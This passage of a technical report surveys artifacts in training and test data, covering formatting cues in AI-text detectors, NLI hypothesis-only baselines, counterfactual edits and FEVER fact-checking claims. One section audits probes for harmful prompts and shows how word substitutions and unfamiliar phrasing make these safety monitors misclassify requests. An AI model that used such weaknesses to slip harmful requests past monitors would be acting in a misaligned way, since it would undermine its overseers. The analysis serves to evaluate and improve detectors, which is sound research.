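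To see whether a given detector uses the formatting, Voznyuk and Grabovoy change it without touching a word. They measure how human and machine-written texts in each collection are typically laid out and call these profiles θ_H and θ_M. They then take the set T of machine-written documents that the detector classifies correctly and impose the human profile on each. The artifact-reliance score is the share of these documents that the detector now calls human:

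ARS = (1/|T|) Σ 1[D(impose(x; θ_H)) = human],

where the sum runs over the documents x in T, D is the detector's decision, and 1[...] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A detector might change its mind after any reformatting, so they repeat the procedure with the machine profile as a placebo and subtract:

ARS_net = ARS − ARS_placebo.

For a public detector released with a collection of ChatGPT answers, the net score on the three collections was between 0.42 and 0.58. But this detector initially recognised only 32% to 44% of the machine-written documents, and those may have been the ones with the most machine-like formatting. So the researchers also measured the average drop in the detector's score over all machine-written documents, again minus the placebo, which was 0.20 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The paper's abstract describes these figures as the share of correct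 decisions reversed, but its results give them as shifts in score.) For RADAR, a detector trained to withstand paraphrasing, the drop was close to zero.

A fourth collection is a useful check because its line breaks appear in the machine-written texts. Imposing the human profile reversed 7.9% of the first detector's correct decisions and the placebo reversed 41.8%, for a net score of −0.34. An unstable detector or a badly chosen set of documents would not explain why the score's sign changed along with the formatting.

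The score works well here because changing line breaks doesn't change who wrote the words. With edited falsehoods, however, the suspected trace can be part of the content. If a researcher suspects that a detector responds to rare names, one version of the test would replace a name with a rare one and the placebo would replace it with a common one, keeping the statement true both times.

A trace in the text also matters only if it reaches the detector. Voznyuk and Grabovoy trained two networks on the collections with the telltale line breaks. RoBERTa scored at least 0.995, while DeBERTa, whose software strips line breaks before the text reaches the network, scored between 0.69 and 0.77.

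### Contrast sets and natural errors

A *contrast set* is a group of small variations on one test example, most of which change the correct label. For *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had specialists write such variations for ten datasets. They count a model as consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every variation right. On IMDb film reviews, a model's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the variations, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the sets. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, the score fell from 79.9 to 54.2 and consistency was 39.0%. People did about as well on the altered reviews as on the originals, so the alterations had not made that task harder. Gardner and colleagues warn that contrast sets can show that a model hasn't learned a distinction but can't confirm that it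 has.

The contrast set's variations were also kept out of training, because a model could learn a simple rule from them. A detector trained on edited negatives has already seen variations of this kind. If the contrast set only turns true statements into false ones, a detector that only recognises edits will label both versions correctly every time. The set therefore also has to include natural falsehoods that somebody has corrected. That detector would call the original falsehood true and the corrected version false, and get both wrong.

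In a transfer test, the researcher scores the detector on natural negatives. This test is the closest to how people will use the detector. Xu and Gao compared injected and natural errors in another collection of agent logs. A classifier that read the words of one turn at a time found 65.7% of the injected errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. On the collection as released, which is about two-thirds injected errors, both scored 50.3%.

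A drop like this does not show what caused it. All the failures in coding tasks were injected and most of those in agentic tasks were natural, so the kind of task varied along with the source of the error. Among agentic failures alone, the word classifier's gap shrank from 45.7 points to 12.5, and with only 68 examples the true difference could be zero. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers of malicious prompts lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on datasets they had not trained on. The dataset-specific shortcuts identified in that study did not account for the loss.

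A surface classifier's success also does not establish that a detector has learned the edit. Across Voznyuk and Grabovoy's ten collections, that success predicted how much the first public detector relied on formatting (rank correlation 0.94), but not how much newly trained detectors lost when moved to other collections (−0.16). A detector can transfer well from one edited dataset to another simply because both builders used the same kinds of edit.

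### A worked audit: probes for malicious prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied several of these tests to probes that detect harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier on a language model's activations at the last word of each prompt, using one collection of malicious prompts and one of harmless ones. The classifier was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

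The first test was whether probes transferred to datasets they had not been trained on. Probes trained on either of two malicious collections classified between 0% and 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench as malicious, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They classified 79% to 95% of unfamiliar harmless prompts as harmless. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious prompts, so an accuracy near zero means that the probe classified almost all of them as harmless. The probe may still have given malicious prompts higher scores than harmless ones, but accuracy at a fixed threshold does not measure this.

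The next test used naive Bayes, a word-count baseline that multiplies together how strongly each word or short phrase suggests each class. It scored between 84% and 100% on the original pairs of collections, and above 95% on most of them. Wording alone could therefore account for nearly all of the probes' success, although the probes may have relied on other features.

To test the probes more directly, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in malicious prompts and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these cleaned prompts as malicious, an accuracy of 8% to 37%.

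This reading needs some care because the paper contradicts itself. The caption for these results says that the probes maintain high accuracy on cleaned prompts, but the table and the text report a collapse. The description of the set-up also predicts that a probe that had learned to detect harm would do worse on cleaned prompts, which makes sense only if those prompts still count as malicious. The rest of the paper treats them as harmless, and the next experiment makes sense only if they are.

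In that experiment, GPT-4o paraphrased the cleaned prompts, and accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious instructions. That is plausible, but the paper reports no test on paraphrased malicious prompts. The transfer results suggest that the probes tend to classify unfamiliar wording as harmless, so they might have classified those prompts as harmless too. In that case, the rise in accuracy would show that phrasing matters, but not that the probes can recognise a harmless request.

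The cleaned prompts are also edited text. GPT-4o was instructed to use replacements that sound or look like the originals, with "lauder clothes" for "launder money" given as an example. The probes were not trained on such edits, so they could not have learned to treat edited text as malicious, but they still had to put some very odd prompts into one of two classes. Making similar substitutions in ordinary harmless prompts would have shown how much the oddness affects the probes' classifications.

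The probes also erred on prompts without those substitutions. They flagged 40% to 80% of the safe questions in XSTest, some of which use alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The underlying models did much better when Wang and colleagues asked them directly whether a prompt was harmful. Three of them correctly classified 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in two malicious and two harmless collections, so these models could draw the distinction that the probes had missed.

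## What did natural language inference datasets reveal?

Researchers first encountered many of these problems in natural language inference (NLI), the task SNLI was built for. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch" and neither entails nor contradicts "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", which is labeled "neutral". The usual partial-input baseline is a classifier that sees only the hypothesis, although the label describes how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

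For SNLI, crowd workers read a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three new sentences (the hypotheses), one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. MultiNLI used a similar procedure with premises from ten sources, including fiction, letters and telephone conversations. Because workers were asked to write new sentences, any traces in the hypotheses are not strictly edit signatures. But some workers probably did edit the premise by deleting a few words. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

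### What the hypothesis gives away

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone, using counts of words and two-word phrases. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI correctly, while always guessing the most common label would score 34.3%. On MultiNLI it scored 52% to 54%, against a baseline of about 35%.

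The words that predicted the labels suggest how workers wrote the hypotheses. Entailed hypotheses often contained general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which could replace "dog", "guitar" and "beach". For neutral ones, workers added plausible details ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason introduced by "because". Contradictions often contained "nobody", "no", "never" and "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because so many photos show dogs. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits, since their worked example about dogs in a field included "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

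No single word accounts for the result, because even the most predictive words are fairly rare. Length also helped predict the label. The median neutral hypothesis had nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of entailed ones had seven or fewer.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the SNLI test set into pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and pairs it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The second group may also be harder for other reasons. Srikanth and Rudinger later rewrote premises and showed that a model can use the premise even when the hypothesis alone is enough to predict the answer.

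Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, 2018) trained a neural network on only the hypotheses of ten datasets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. These five datasets show how much the results varied.

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to order | 69.0% | 34.3% |
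| MultiNLI | Workers wrote them to order | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | Templates filled automatically | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| FN+ | A program replaced one word of the premise | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun in the premise | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The high score on SPR has a more benign explanation than the others. Its hypotheses are about the participants in an event, and the network correctly classified the claim that experts were sentient as true and the claim that a campaign was sentient as false. It had learned facts about experts and campaigns, though it had not inferred anything from the premise.

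### Two datasets made by editing

FN+ and DPR are closer to the datasets in this report because their builders made the hypotheses by altering the premises. In DPR, both classes go through the same edit. The premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient" becomes either "because dogs are obedient" or "because people are obedient". The replacement gives no clue to which is right, and the hypothesis-only network scored at chance. That is only weak evidence of a clean dataset, because the best published system that used both sentences had also scored 49.5%. These networks may have been unable to learn anything from 3,400 examples.

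FN+ also has edits in both classes, but they differ in quality. Its builders made the entailed hypotheses by swapping in a paraphrase, for example changing "the way the system works" to "the way the framework works". They made the non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a word that people had rejected as a paraphrase, which could produce ungrammatical text such as "the way the system creations".

To see whether the network was using bad grammar as a cue, Poliak and colleagues read 200 hypotheses, 50 for each combination of correct label and guess. Among the entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical when the network guessed "entailed" and 68% when it guessed "not entailed". Among those that were not entailed, the figures were 38% and 20%. So grammar was correlated with the guess even among hypotheses with the same label. FN+ already contained edits that kept the label, but they didn't remove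 the cue because they were less clumsy than the edits that changed it.

### Revising text to reverse its label

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, used editing to counter artifacts. They asked crowd workers to revise IMDb film reviews so that favourable ones became unfavourable and vice versa, while keeping the reviews coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. For SNLI, workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis, but not both, to produce a version for each of the two other labels. Other workers checked the results, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the SNLI data.

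The unedited words should stop predicting the label, as in any minimal pair. For example, a bad review of a horror film still contains "horror" after a worker has made it favourable. Gardner and colleagues showed for competency problems that such edits also reverse the unedited words' correlation with the label in the revised texts, so the remedy depends on combining the original and revised texts.

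Classifiers learned rather different things from the original and revised reviews when trained on each set separately. A linear classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% of original reviews right but only 51.0% of revised ones. When Kaushik and colleagues trained it on revised reviews instead, it got 91.2% of revised reviews right and 58.3% of originals. The second result is more worrying for anyone who trains a detector on edited text. The revised reviews were easier to classify than natural ones, perhaps because workers so often inserted words such as "great" and "bad", but little of what the classifier learned from them helped it classify the originals. BERT, a network pretrained on a large amount of text, dropped less when trained on revised reviews, from 90.8% on revised reviews to 80.4% on originals.

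BERT scored higher after training on both kinds of review than on originals alone. Trained on 1,700 of each, it scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on 3,400 originals. On Yelp reviews it scored 89.4% compared with 85.3%, and on tweets 82.9% compared with 79.3%.

On SNLI, a hypothesis-only network's accuracy fell from 60.2% to 44.0% when the researchers trained it on the combined data instead of the same number of original pairs. The drop was inevitable because each original hypothesis now appeared with three premises, each with a different label. The accuracy of a BERT model that read both sentences rose from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with revised premises but fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on ordinary SNLI.

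Kaushik and colleagues also ran the test for an edit signature, training classifiers to tell revised text from originals. BERT was right about 77.3% of film reviews, where guessing would score 50%. On SNLI it scored 64.8% for revised premises and 69.7% for revised hypotheses. Two thirds of those SNLI texts were revisions, so always answering "revised" would score 66.7%. Scores near that baseline don't rule out an edit signature, because a classifier can get them and still rank most revisions above most originals. AUROC would have measured that ranking.

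The trace of editing in the film reviews did little harm because workers edited in both directions, from favourable to unfavourable and the reverse, so recognising a revision did not help predict sentiment. Most datasets of edited negatives are edited in only one direction. If every original review had been favourable and every revision unfavourable, a classifier could have scored about 77% on sentiment just by recognising revisions.

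### Does training on revised text help?

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on the 8,300 original and revised SNLI pairs. They also trained it on 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on just the 1,700 originals that workers had revised. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa did better when trained on the originals and revisions together than on the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than when trained on the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

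One likely reason is that small edits repeat most of the original text. The revised set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary sets. Models trained on the revised set also did worse than those trained on either alternative on a test that appends "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. The added phrase doesn't change the correct answer, but it contains "not", and Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions had strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

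Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain the disappointing results with a linear model. A text is a list of numbers x, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Some of the numbers are genuine features x_r, whose relation to the label holds everywhere. The rest are spurious features x_s, whose relation to the label may change. Given the label,

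x_r ~ N(yμ_r, I) and x_s ~ N(yμ_s, I),

so each feature is random noise around an average whose sign depends on the label. The learner predicts y as wᵀx and chooses the weights w by least squares. If μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, ordinary data gives the weights μ_r/3 and μ_s/3. The learner relies on both kinds of feature equally because nothing in the data distinguishes them.

An ideal editor reverses the label by moving x_r to the average for the other label, a shift of −2yμ_r, and leaves x_s alone. Each value of x_s then appears once with each label, so its weight falls to zero. The method is attractive because it works without anyone knowing what the spurious features are. But a genuine feature that the editor leaves alone also gets a weight of zero.

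Suppose the editor changes only some of the genuine features, and let a be their share of the squared length of μ_r, so that a = 1 means the editor changes them all. Joshi and He compare the learner's predictions with those of an ideal learner that uses every genuine feature and no spurious ones, on test data where the spurious features no longer depend on the label. Without edits, the average squared difference is 1/6. With incomplete edits, it is

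(1 − a)/(2(1 + a)),

which is larger than 1/6 whenever a is below 1/2. Edited data therefore does worse than unedited data if the edits cover less than half of the genuine signal. (The paper gives the threshold as (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. Its proof leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited genuine features, which both depend on the label. Including it gives the formula above.)

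The edits in this model change genuine features and leave no other trace. The loss comes entirely from features the editor never changed, so removing every edit signature from a dataset would not prevent it. The loss also occurs if every edit turns a true statement into a false one, because an unedited feature then has the same average in both classes. For example, a detector trained on false statements made only by swapping place names could ignore wrong dates.

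To test this, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI revisions by type of edit and trained a separate RoBERTa model on each type, using 700 originals and their 700 revisions. They compared each model with one trained on 1,400 ordinary examples.

| Training data | Accuracy on insertions | Accuracy on word replacements | Accuracy on negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 74.9% | 75.2% | 69.3% |
| Insertions | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% |
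| Word replacements | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% |

Each model did best on the type of edit it had seen and worse than the ordinary model on the other two, but not all of these results are robust. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different samples, the model trained on word replacements beat the ordinary model on insertions, 74.0% to 71.4%. The model trained on insertions still trailed the ordinary model by 9 points on negations, though that test set has only 80 examples. With 7,000 training examples, a tenth of them revisions, most of the loss in accuracy on other types of edit disappeared. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question dataset, training on word replacements improved accuracy on every other type of edit tested.

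The variety of edits seems to matter more than the number of examples. When Joshi and He included more types of edit but kept the number of examples fixed, accuracy on MultiNLI rose. When they increased the number of examples instead, revised data beat ordinary data only with fewer than about 2,000 examples. Revised data also raised BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered that of RoBERTa, the stronger model, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

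The results also confirmed Huang and colleagues' suspicion about negation. The revision procedure was meant to remove the association between negation and contradiction, but it strengthened it. Contradictions made up a larger share of hypotheses containing a negation in the revised data than in the original data. The model trained on revisions scored 55.7% on MultiNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, compared with 63.3% for the ordinary model.

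### The case for revised data

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) give the best defence of the method in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Their paper appeared before Joshi and He's, so it isn't a reply to it, but the two arguments are easy to compare because both use linear models.

In the simplest version, a genuine feature x₁ causes the label, and a spurious feature x₂ is correlated with x₁ because they share a hidden cause. Least squares gives x₂ zero weight if x₁ is observed exactly, but some weight if x₁ is observed with noise, because x₂ then carries information about x₁ that the noise obscures. The researchers liken this noise to a network's imperfect representation of a text when it learns from limited data. Revising x₁ directly removes its correlation with x₂, so x₂ no longer helps predict the label, even when x₁ is noisy.

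The model also predicts that corrupting the words that workers edited should hurt a classifier on new kinds of text more than corrupting the rest. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words in the training reviews with random ones. When they replaced all the edited words, a linear classifier lost about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. When they replaced all the other words, it lost about 10 points on IMDb and gained 1.5 on Yelp. BERT lost 31.4 points on Yelp when they replaced the edited words and 13.6 when they replaced the others. Words chosen by automatic measures of importance did not show this pattern, which suggests that the human editors had identified something those measures did not capture.

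The noise test is good evidence that the edited words carry real information about sentiment. Joshi and He agree, but they object that the edits miss other genuine features, which the test doesn't measure. Revised film reviews may also cover more of the genuine signal than revised hypotheses do, because a review usually has several opinions to reverse, whereas a single word can change the label of a one-sentence hypothesis.

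The results also depend on who does the editing. The same paper tested four automatic methods for reversing the sentiment of a review. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 61.8% to 78.4% when trained with their output, 80.0% with additional original reviews and 83.3% with human revisions. Those methods date from 2017 to 2020, and current language models edit far more fluently. The size of the edit may be another limit. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a language model made larger and looser changes, which in some settings worked better for sentiment than the human revisions.

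### Hypotheses written by language models

Dataset builders now often use language models in place of crowd workers. For *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models a third of the captions from SNLI's training set and nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers received. They then trained BERT on the hypotheses alone. It scored 96% on GPT-4's hypotheses, 91% on Llama 2's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on the original SNLI hypotheses.

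The models repeated themselves much more than people did. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 44,500 contradictions. Words from the examples in the instructions, such as "There" and "couch", also came to predict a label. In a fuller version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), a classifier limited to ten words scored above 60% on each model's hypotheses, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

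Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. A builder who checked only label accuracy would have preferred GPT-4's dataset, even though it was the easiest to solve without the premise. The models are older and the researchers deliberately left their output unfiltered, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. But many builders still obtain false or deceptive text the same way, by using one prompt many thousands of times.

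More recent work uses a language model to edit the premise instead. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, searched SNLI for telling phrases such as "nobody is", which appeared only in contradictions. GPT-5 mini then altered the premises of pairs containing these phrases so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same, which left each phrase with two conflicting labels. After training on these pairs, a small network got both members of a test pair right 81.0% of the time, up from 63.5%. (Another approach is to change the training method, as *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) does.)

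The same procedure produced the training and test pairs, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with GPT-5 mini's edits. The edits also introduce a new cue, because they turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral pairs into one or the other, leaving no edited pair neutral. A network that recognised an edited premise could rule out the neutral label. Training a classifier on the premises alone would show whether this happens.

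One new dataset that passes the hypothesis-only test is *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian cultures. Models' F1 scores were 21% to 29% without the premise and 77% to 88% with it. The paper concludes that simple artifacts are not a problem, since guessing would score 33.3%. However, the scores come from two general-purpose Gemma models that were apparently not trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they would have had no chance to learn which words go with which labels. F1 can also fall well below a third if a model gives nearly the same answer every time.

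### Where the comparison with safety data breaks down

A hypothesis in an NLI dataset has no label without its premise, so a high hypothesis-only score on SNLI is a clear warning of artifacts. Most safety datasets lack this advantage. For example, "The city of Baghdad is in China" is false whatever accompanies it, so a model that has learned some geography can label it correctly without any artifact. The same was true of the network that had learned that experts are sentient.

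*Judging by the Cover* (2026), which looks for surface cues in tests of truthfulness, describes this difficulty. When a pretrained model picks the true answer from a pair without seeing the question, it mostly draws on knowledge of the world. The paper also cites a small language model that reached 83% on a revised version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, after training on the answer choices alone. That score could reflect knowledge, artifacts or both. A classifier that only counts words or measures length has far less knowledge to draw on, so its success would be stronger evidence of artifacts in how the builders wrote the answers.

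The learners also differ. Most of the NLI experiments trained a whole network, so training could change the network's internal features to fit the dataset. A linear probe can only combine features already in a model's activations. This restriction might protect the probe from the loss in Joshi and He's model, if the probed model represents wrong places and wrong dates in the same way. But it might also make the problem worse, if the activations separate edited text from unedited text more cleanly than they separate false from true.

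## What happened when fact-checking claims were made by altering Wikipedia sentences?

Fact-checking datasets fall between natural language inference and the safety datasets. The task is to decide whether a given text supports or refutes a claim, though a model could reject a claim such as "Fiji's largest island is Kauai" from memory. The claim corresponds to the hypothesis in SNLI, so the usual baseline is given only the claim.

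*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes a popular dataset of 185,445 fact-checking claims made from Wikipedia sentences. An annotator read one sentence from a Wikipedia page's introduction and wrote claims that each stated one fact from it. The annotator then altered these claims in one of six ways: paraphrasing, negating, swapping in a similar entity or relation, swapping in a dissimilar one, making the claim more general, or making it more specific.

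In a separate step, annotators who did not know which sentence a claim came from searched Wikipedia for evidence and labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", so the edit did not set the label. Some edits leave a true claim true, as a paraphrase should. FEVER therefore has edited text in every class, unlike most datasets of edited negatives. But the kind of edit still correlates with the label, because true claims are usually labelled "refuted" after being negated but not after being paraphrased.

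Thorne and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. In trials, most annotators struggled to negate a claim without adding "not", so the researchers changed the interface to highlight alterations that contained the word.

### The phrases that gave refuted claims away

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, looked for two-word phrases that predict a label. They scored each phrase w and label l by

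LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) · log(p(l | w)/p(l)),

which is high for phrases that are both common and closely tied to the label. These are six of the ten highest-scoring phrases for refuted claims.

| Phrase in the claim | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 83% | 90% |
| "yet to" | 90% | 96% |
| "refused to" | 87% | 97% |
| "failed to" | 88% | 96% |
| "only ever" | 86% | 82% |
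| "unable to" | 88% | 95% |
| Any claim | 20% | 33% |

Most of these phrases negate a sentence without using "not". The highlighting may have led annotators to replace one cue with several others, a risk Feder and colleagues warned of. But nobody collected claims without the highlighting for comparison. Schuster and colleagues estimate that phrases like these could reveal the label of about 34% of refuted claims.

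Some phrases also predicted that a claim was supported. In the training set, 90% of claims containing "person who" and 72% of those containing "at least" were supported, compared with 55% of all claims. Both phrases seem to come from the instruction to make a claim more general. If so, FEVER's label-preserving edits did not work as controls for the negations, because they were a different kind of edit and introduced their own phrases, which predicted the "supported" label.

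A BERT classifier that saw only the claims was right 61.7% of the time, where guessing would score 33.3%. Some of that accuracy could come from knowledge, since BERT had trained on Wikipedia. To check, the researchers trained a simpler network twice. It scored 57.3% with word vectors learned from a large body of text and 54.1% with random ones, so most of the advantage over guessing didn't require knowledge from outside FEVER.

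The best system in FEVER's shared task scored 69.7%, only 8 points more than the claim-only BERT. This gap understates how useful the evidence is, because the system had to find its evidence first. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation*, Thorne and Vlachos (2020) compared RoBERTa models that were given the evidence with models that were not.

| | Claim only | Claim and evidence | Guessing |
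|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 61.5% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Supported or refuted only | 79.1% | 92.2% | 50.0% |

The claim alone accounts for about half of the full model's advantage over guessing when there are three labels, and about 69% when there are two. The two-label version is closer to what most falsehood detectors do.

### The symmetric test set

Schuster and colleagues tested whether models that are given the evidence actually use it, by building a test set in which the claim alone doesn't help predict the label. They took a claim and its evidence, then wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that stated the opposite fact. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs.

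| | "He played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons" | "He played for the Giants and no other team" |
|---|---|---|
| "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | Supported | Refuted |

Every claim and every piece of evidence appears once with each label. The phrase "did not" therefore doesn't help predict the label, and a classifier that sees only the claim or only the evidence can do no better than 50% on each group of four pairs. The set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals that the shared-task system had classified correctly. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with 94% of the labels.

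The researchers tested that system (NSMN), an older network (ESIM) and BERT. They also trained ESIM and BERT with a reweighting method meant to remove the cues.

| Model and training | FEVER development set | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| ESIM, reweighted | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |
| BERT, reweighted | 84.6% | 61.6% |

Scores just under 60% are a little better than they look. Each original pair gave rise to three new ones. Suppose a classifier ignored the evidence and got the original right. It would then get the same claim wrong with the new evidence, and get exactly one of the two pairs with the new claim right, for a score of 33% on the new pairs. The models scored higher, so they did use the evidence some of the time, as Srikanth and Rudinger later found for SNLI.

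Another possible cause of the fall is that much of the new evidence is false. Johnson did play for the Lakers, for example, and a model that learned this in pretraining might rely on it instead of the text. But ESIM, which used only pretrained word vectors and had far less stored knowledge than BERT, still fell by 25 points, compared with 28 for BERT. This suggests that stored knowledge was not the main problem.

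The reweighting gives each training example i an extra weight αᵢ ≥ 0, so that it counts 1 + αᵢ times. For every phrase j and label c, the bias bⱼᶜ is the share of the phrase's total weight that falls on claims with that label. The method chooses the weights that minimise

Σⱼ max_c bⱼᶜ + λ‖α‖,

where the second term keeps the weights small. Suppose 83 of 100 claims with "did not" are refuted. To bring that share down to 35%, the 17 others must each count about nine times.

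In the reweighted data, the refuted share was 35% for "did not" and close to a third for the other top phrases. Yet BERT recovered only 3.3 of the 28 points it had lost, and its FEVER score dropped by 1.6 points. ESIM recovered 3.4 points and dropped 4.8 on FEVER. Balancing the phrases one at a time evidently left most of the problem in place. Combinations of words could still predict the label, as Schwartz and Stanovsky would expect, and the method doesn't require a model to read the evidence.

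Direct practice on symmetric pairs did more. Thorne and Vlachos took a BERT model already trained on FEVER and trained it further on about 700 of them. Its accuracy on other symmetric pairs rose from 74.8% to 87.1%, but on FEVER it fell from 86.9% to 78.8%, partly because the symmetric pairs have no "not enough information" class. They then added a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most to FEVER,

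Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is a parameter's old value and Fᵢ estimates how sensitive the model's predictions are to it. That gave 85.1% on symmetric pairs and 82.2% on FEVER. Their starting figure of 74.8% is not comparable with the 58.3% above, because two versions of the symmetric set exist, as Schmaltz and Beam (2020) point out in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*. As in Román Jaimes's experiment, some of the gain may also be familiarity with the style of the edits.

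### Claims that nobody altered

Such cues also come from sources other than editing. Thorne and Vlachos ran the same comparison on two collections of claims that people had made in public and journalists had checked. On MultiFC, RoBERTa scored 46.0% from the claim alone and 44.8% with the accompanying text. On a true-or-false version of Liar-Plus, it scored 72.6% from the claim alone and 70.5% with the text. Thorne and Vlachos don't say how often always guessing the most common label would have been right, so these figures are hard to interpret.

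Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, trained a word-count classifier on claims alone and compared its macro-F1 with that of random guesses. The classifier beat random guessing by 13.7 points on AVeriTeC (claims from the open web), 15.0 on ClimateFEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck (social-media claims about the climate). On SciFact, where people wrote the false claims by negating true ones, it did so by only 6.5 points.

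One would expect the opposite if editing were the main cause. But SciFact has only 1,409 claims, the fewest of the four, so the classifier had little to learn from. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports a claim-only model that scored well above chance on SciFact and attributes this to artifacts in the claims. When the model was trained on automatically generated claims and negations instead, its score on SciFact fell almost to chance. The generated claims may still contain cues of their own that would not help on SciFact. Testing the model on held-out generated claims would have shown whether they do.

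On ClimateCheck, the word-count classifier scored 59.5, while the first- and second-place systems from a 2025 fact-checking contest on AVeriTeC scored 28.7 and 31.5 with evidence. The classifier had the advantage of training on ClimateCheck's own labels. Poor evidence also mattered, since Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy dropped by 24.4 points when Usmanova and colleagues gave it the documents their search had found.

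The evidence, rather than the claim, can reveal the label. Hansen, Hansen and Chaves Lima (2021), in *Automatic Fake News Detection*, found that models for political claims most often did best when they saw the evidence without the claim. The pattern varies by fact-checking site. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) reports that a claim-only model did much worse than an evidence-only one on claims from PolitiFact, but did better than it on claims from Snopes once the comparison left out evidence that gave away the fact-checkers' verdict.

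Thorne and Vlachos think the cues in FEVER are a worse problem than those in Liar-Plus and MultiFC, because FEVER's cues come from annotators' mental shortcuts, while the others reflect political viewpoints.

An annotator's habit of writing "yet to" doesn't help predict the labels of claims that annotators didn't write, whereas a cue from a speaker's politics may keep some predictive value on new claims by similar speakers, at least until the topics or the speakers change.

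### Real revisions

VitaminC avoids altered claims by starting from changes that Wikipedia editors made. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, collected about 200 million revisions and used a classifier to pick out some 305,000 edited sentences. Annotators judged that 107,056 changed a fact. For each of these, annotators wrote two claims where possible, one true only of the old sentence and one true only of the new. When an editor updated the Prius's sales from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, one claim was that sales were below 5 million and the other was that they were above it. The real revisions produced 325,724 pairs of claim and evidence, and annotators added 163,180 by altering evidence from FEVER.

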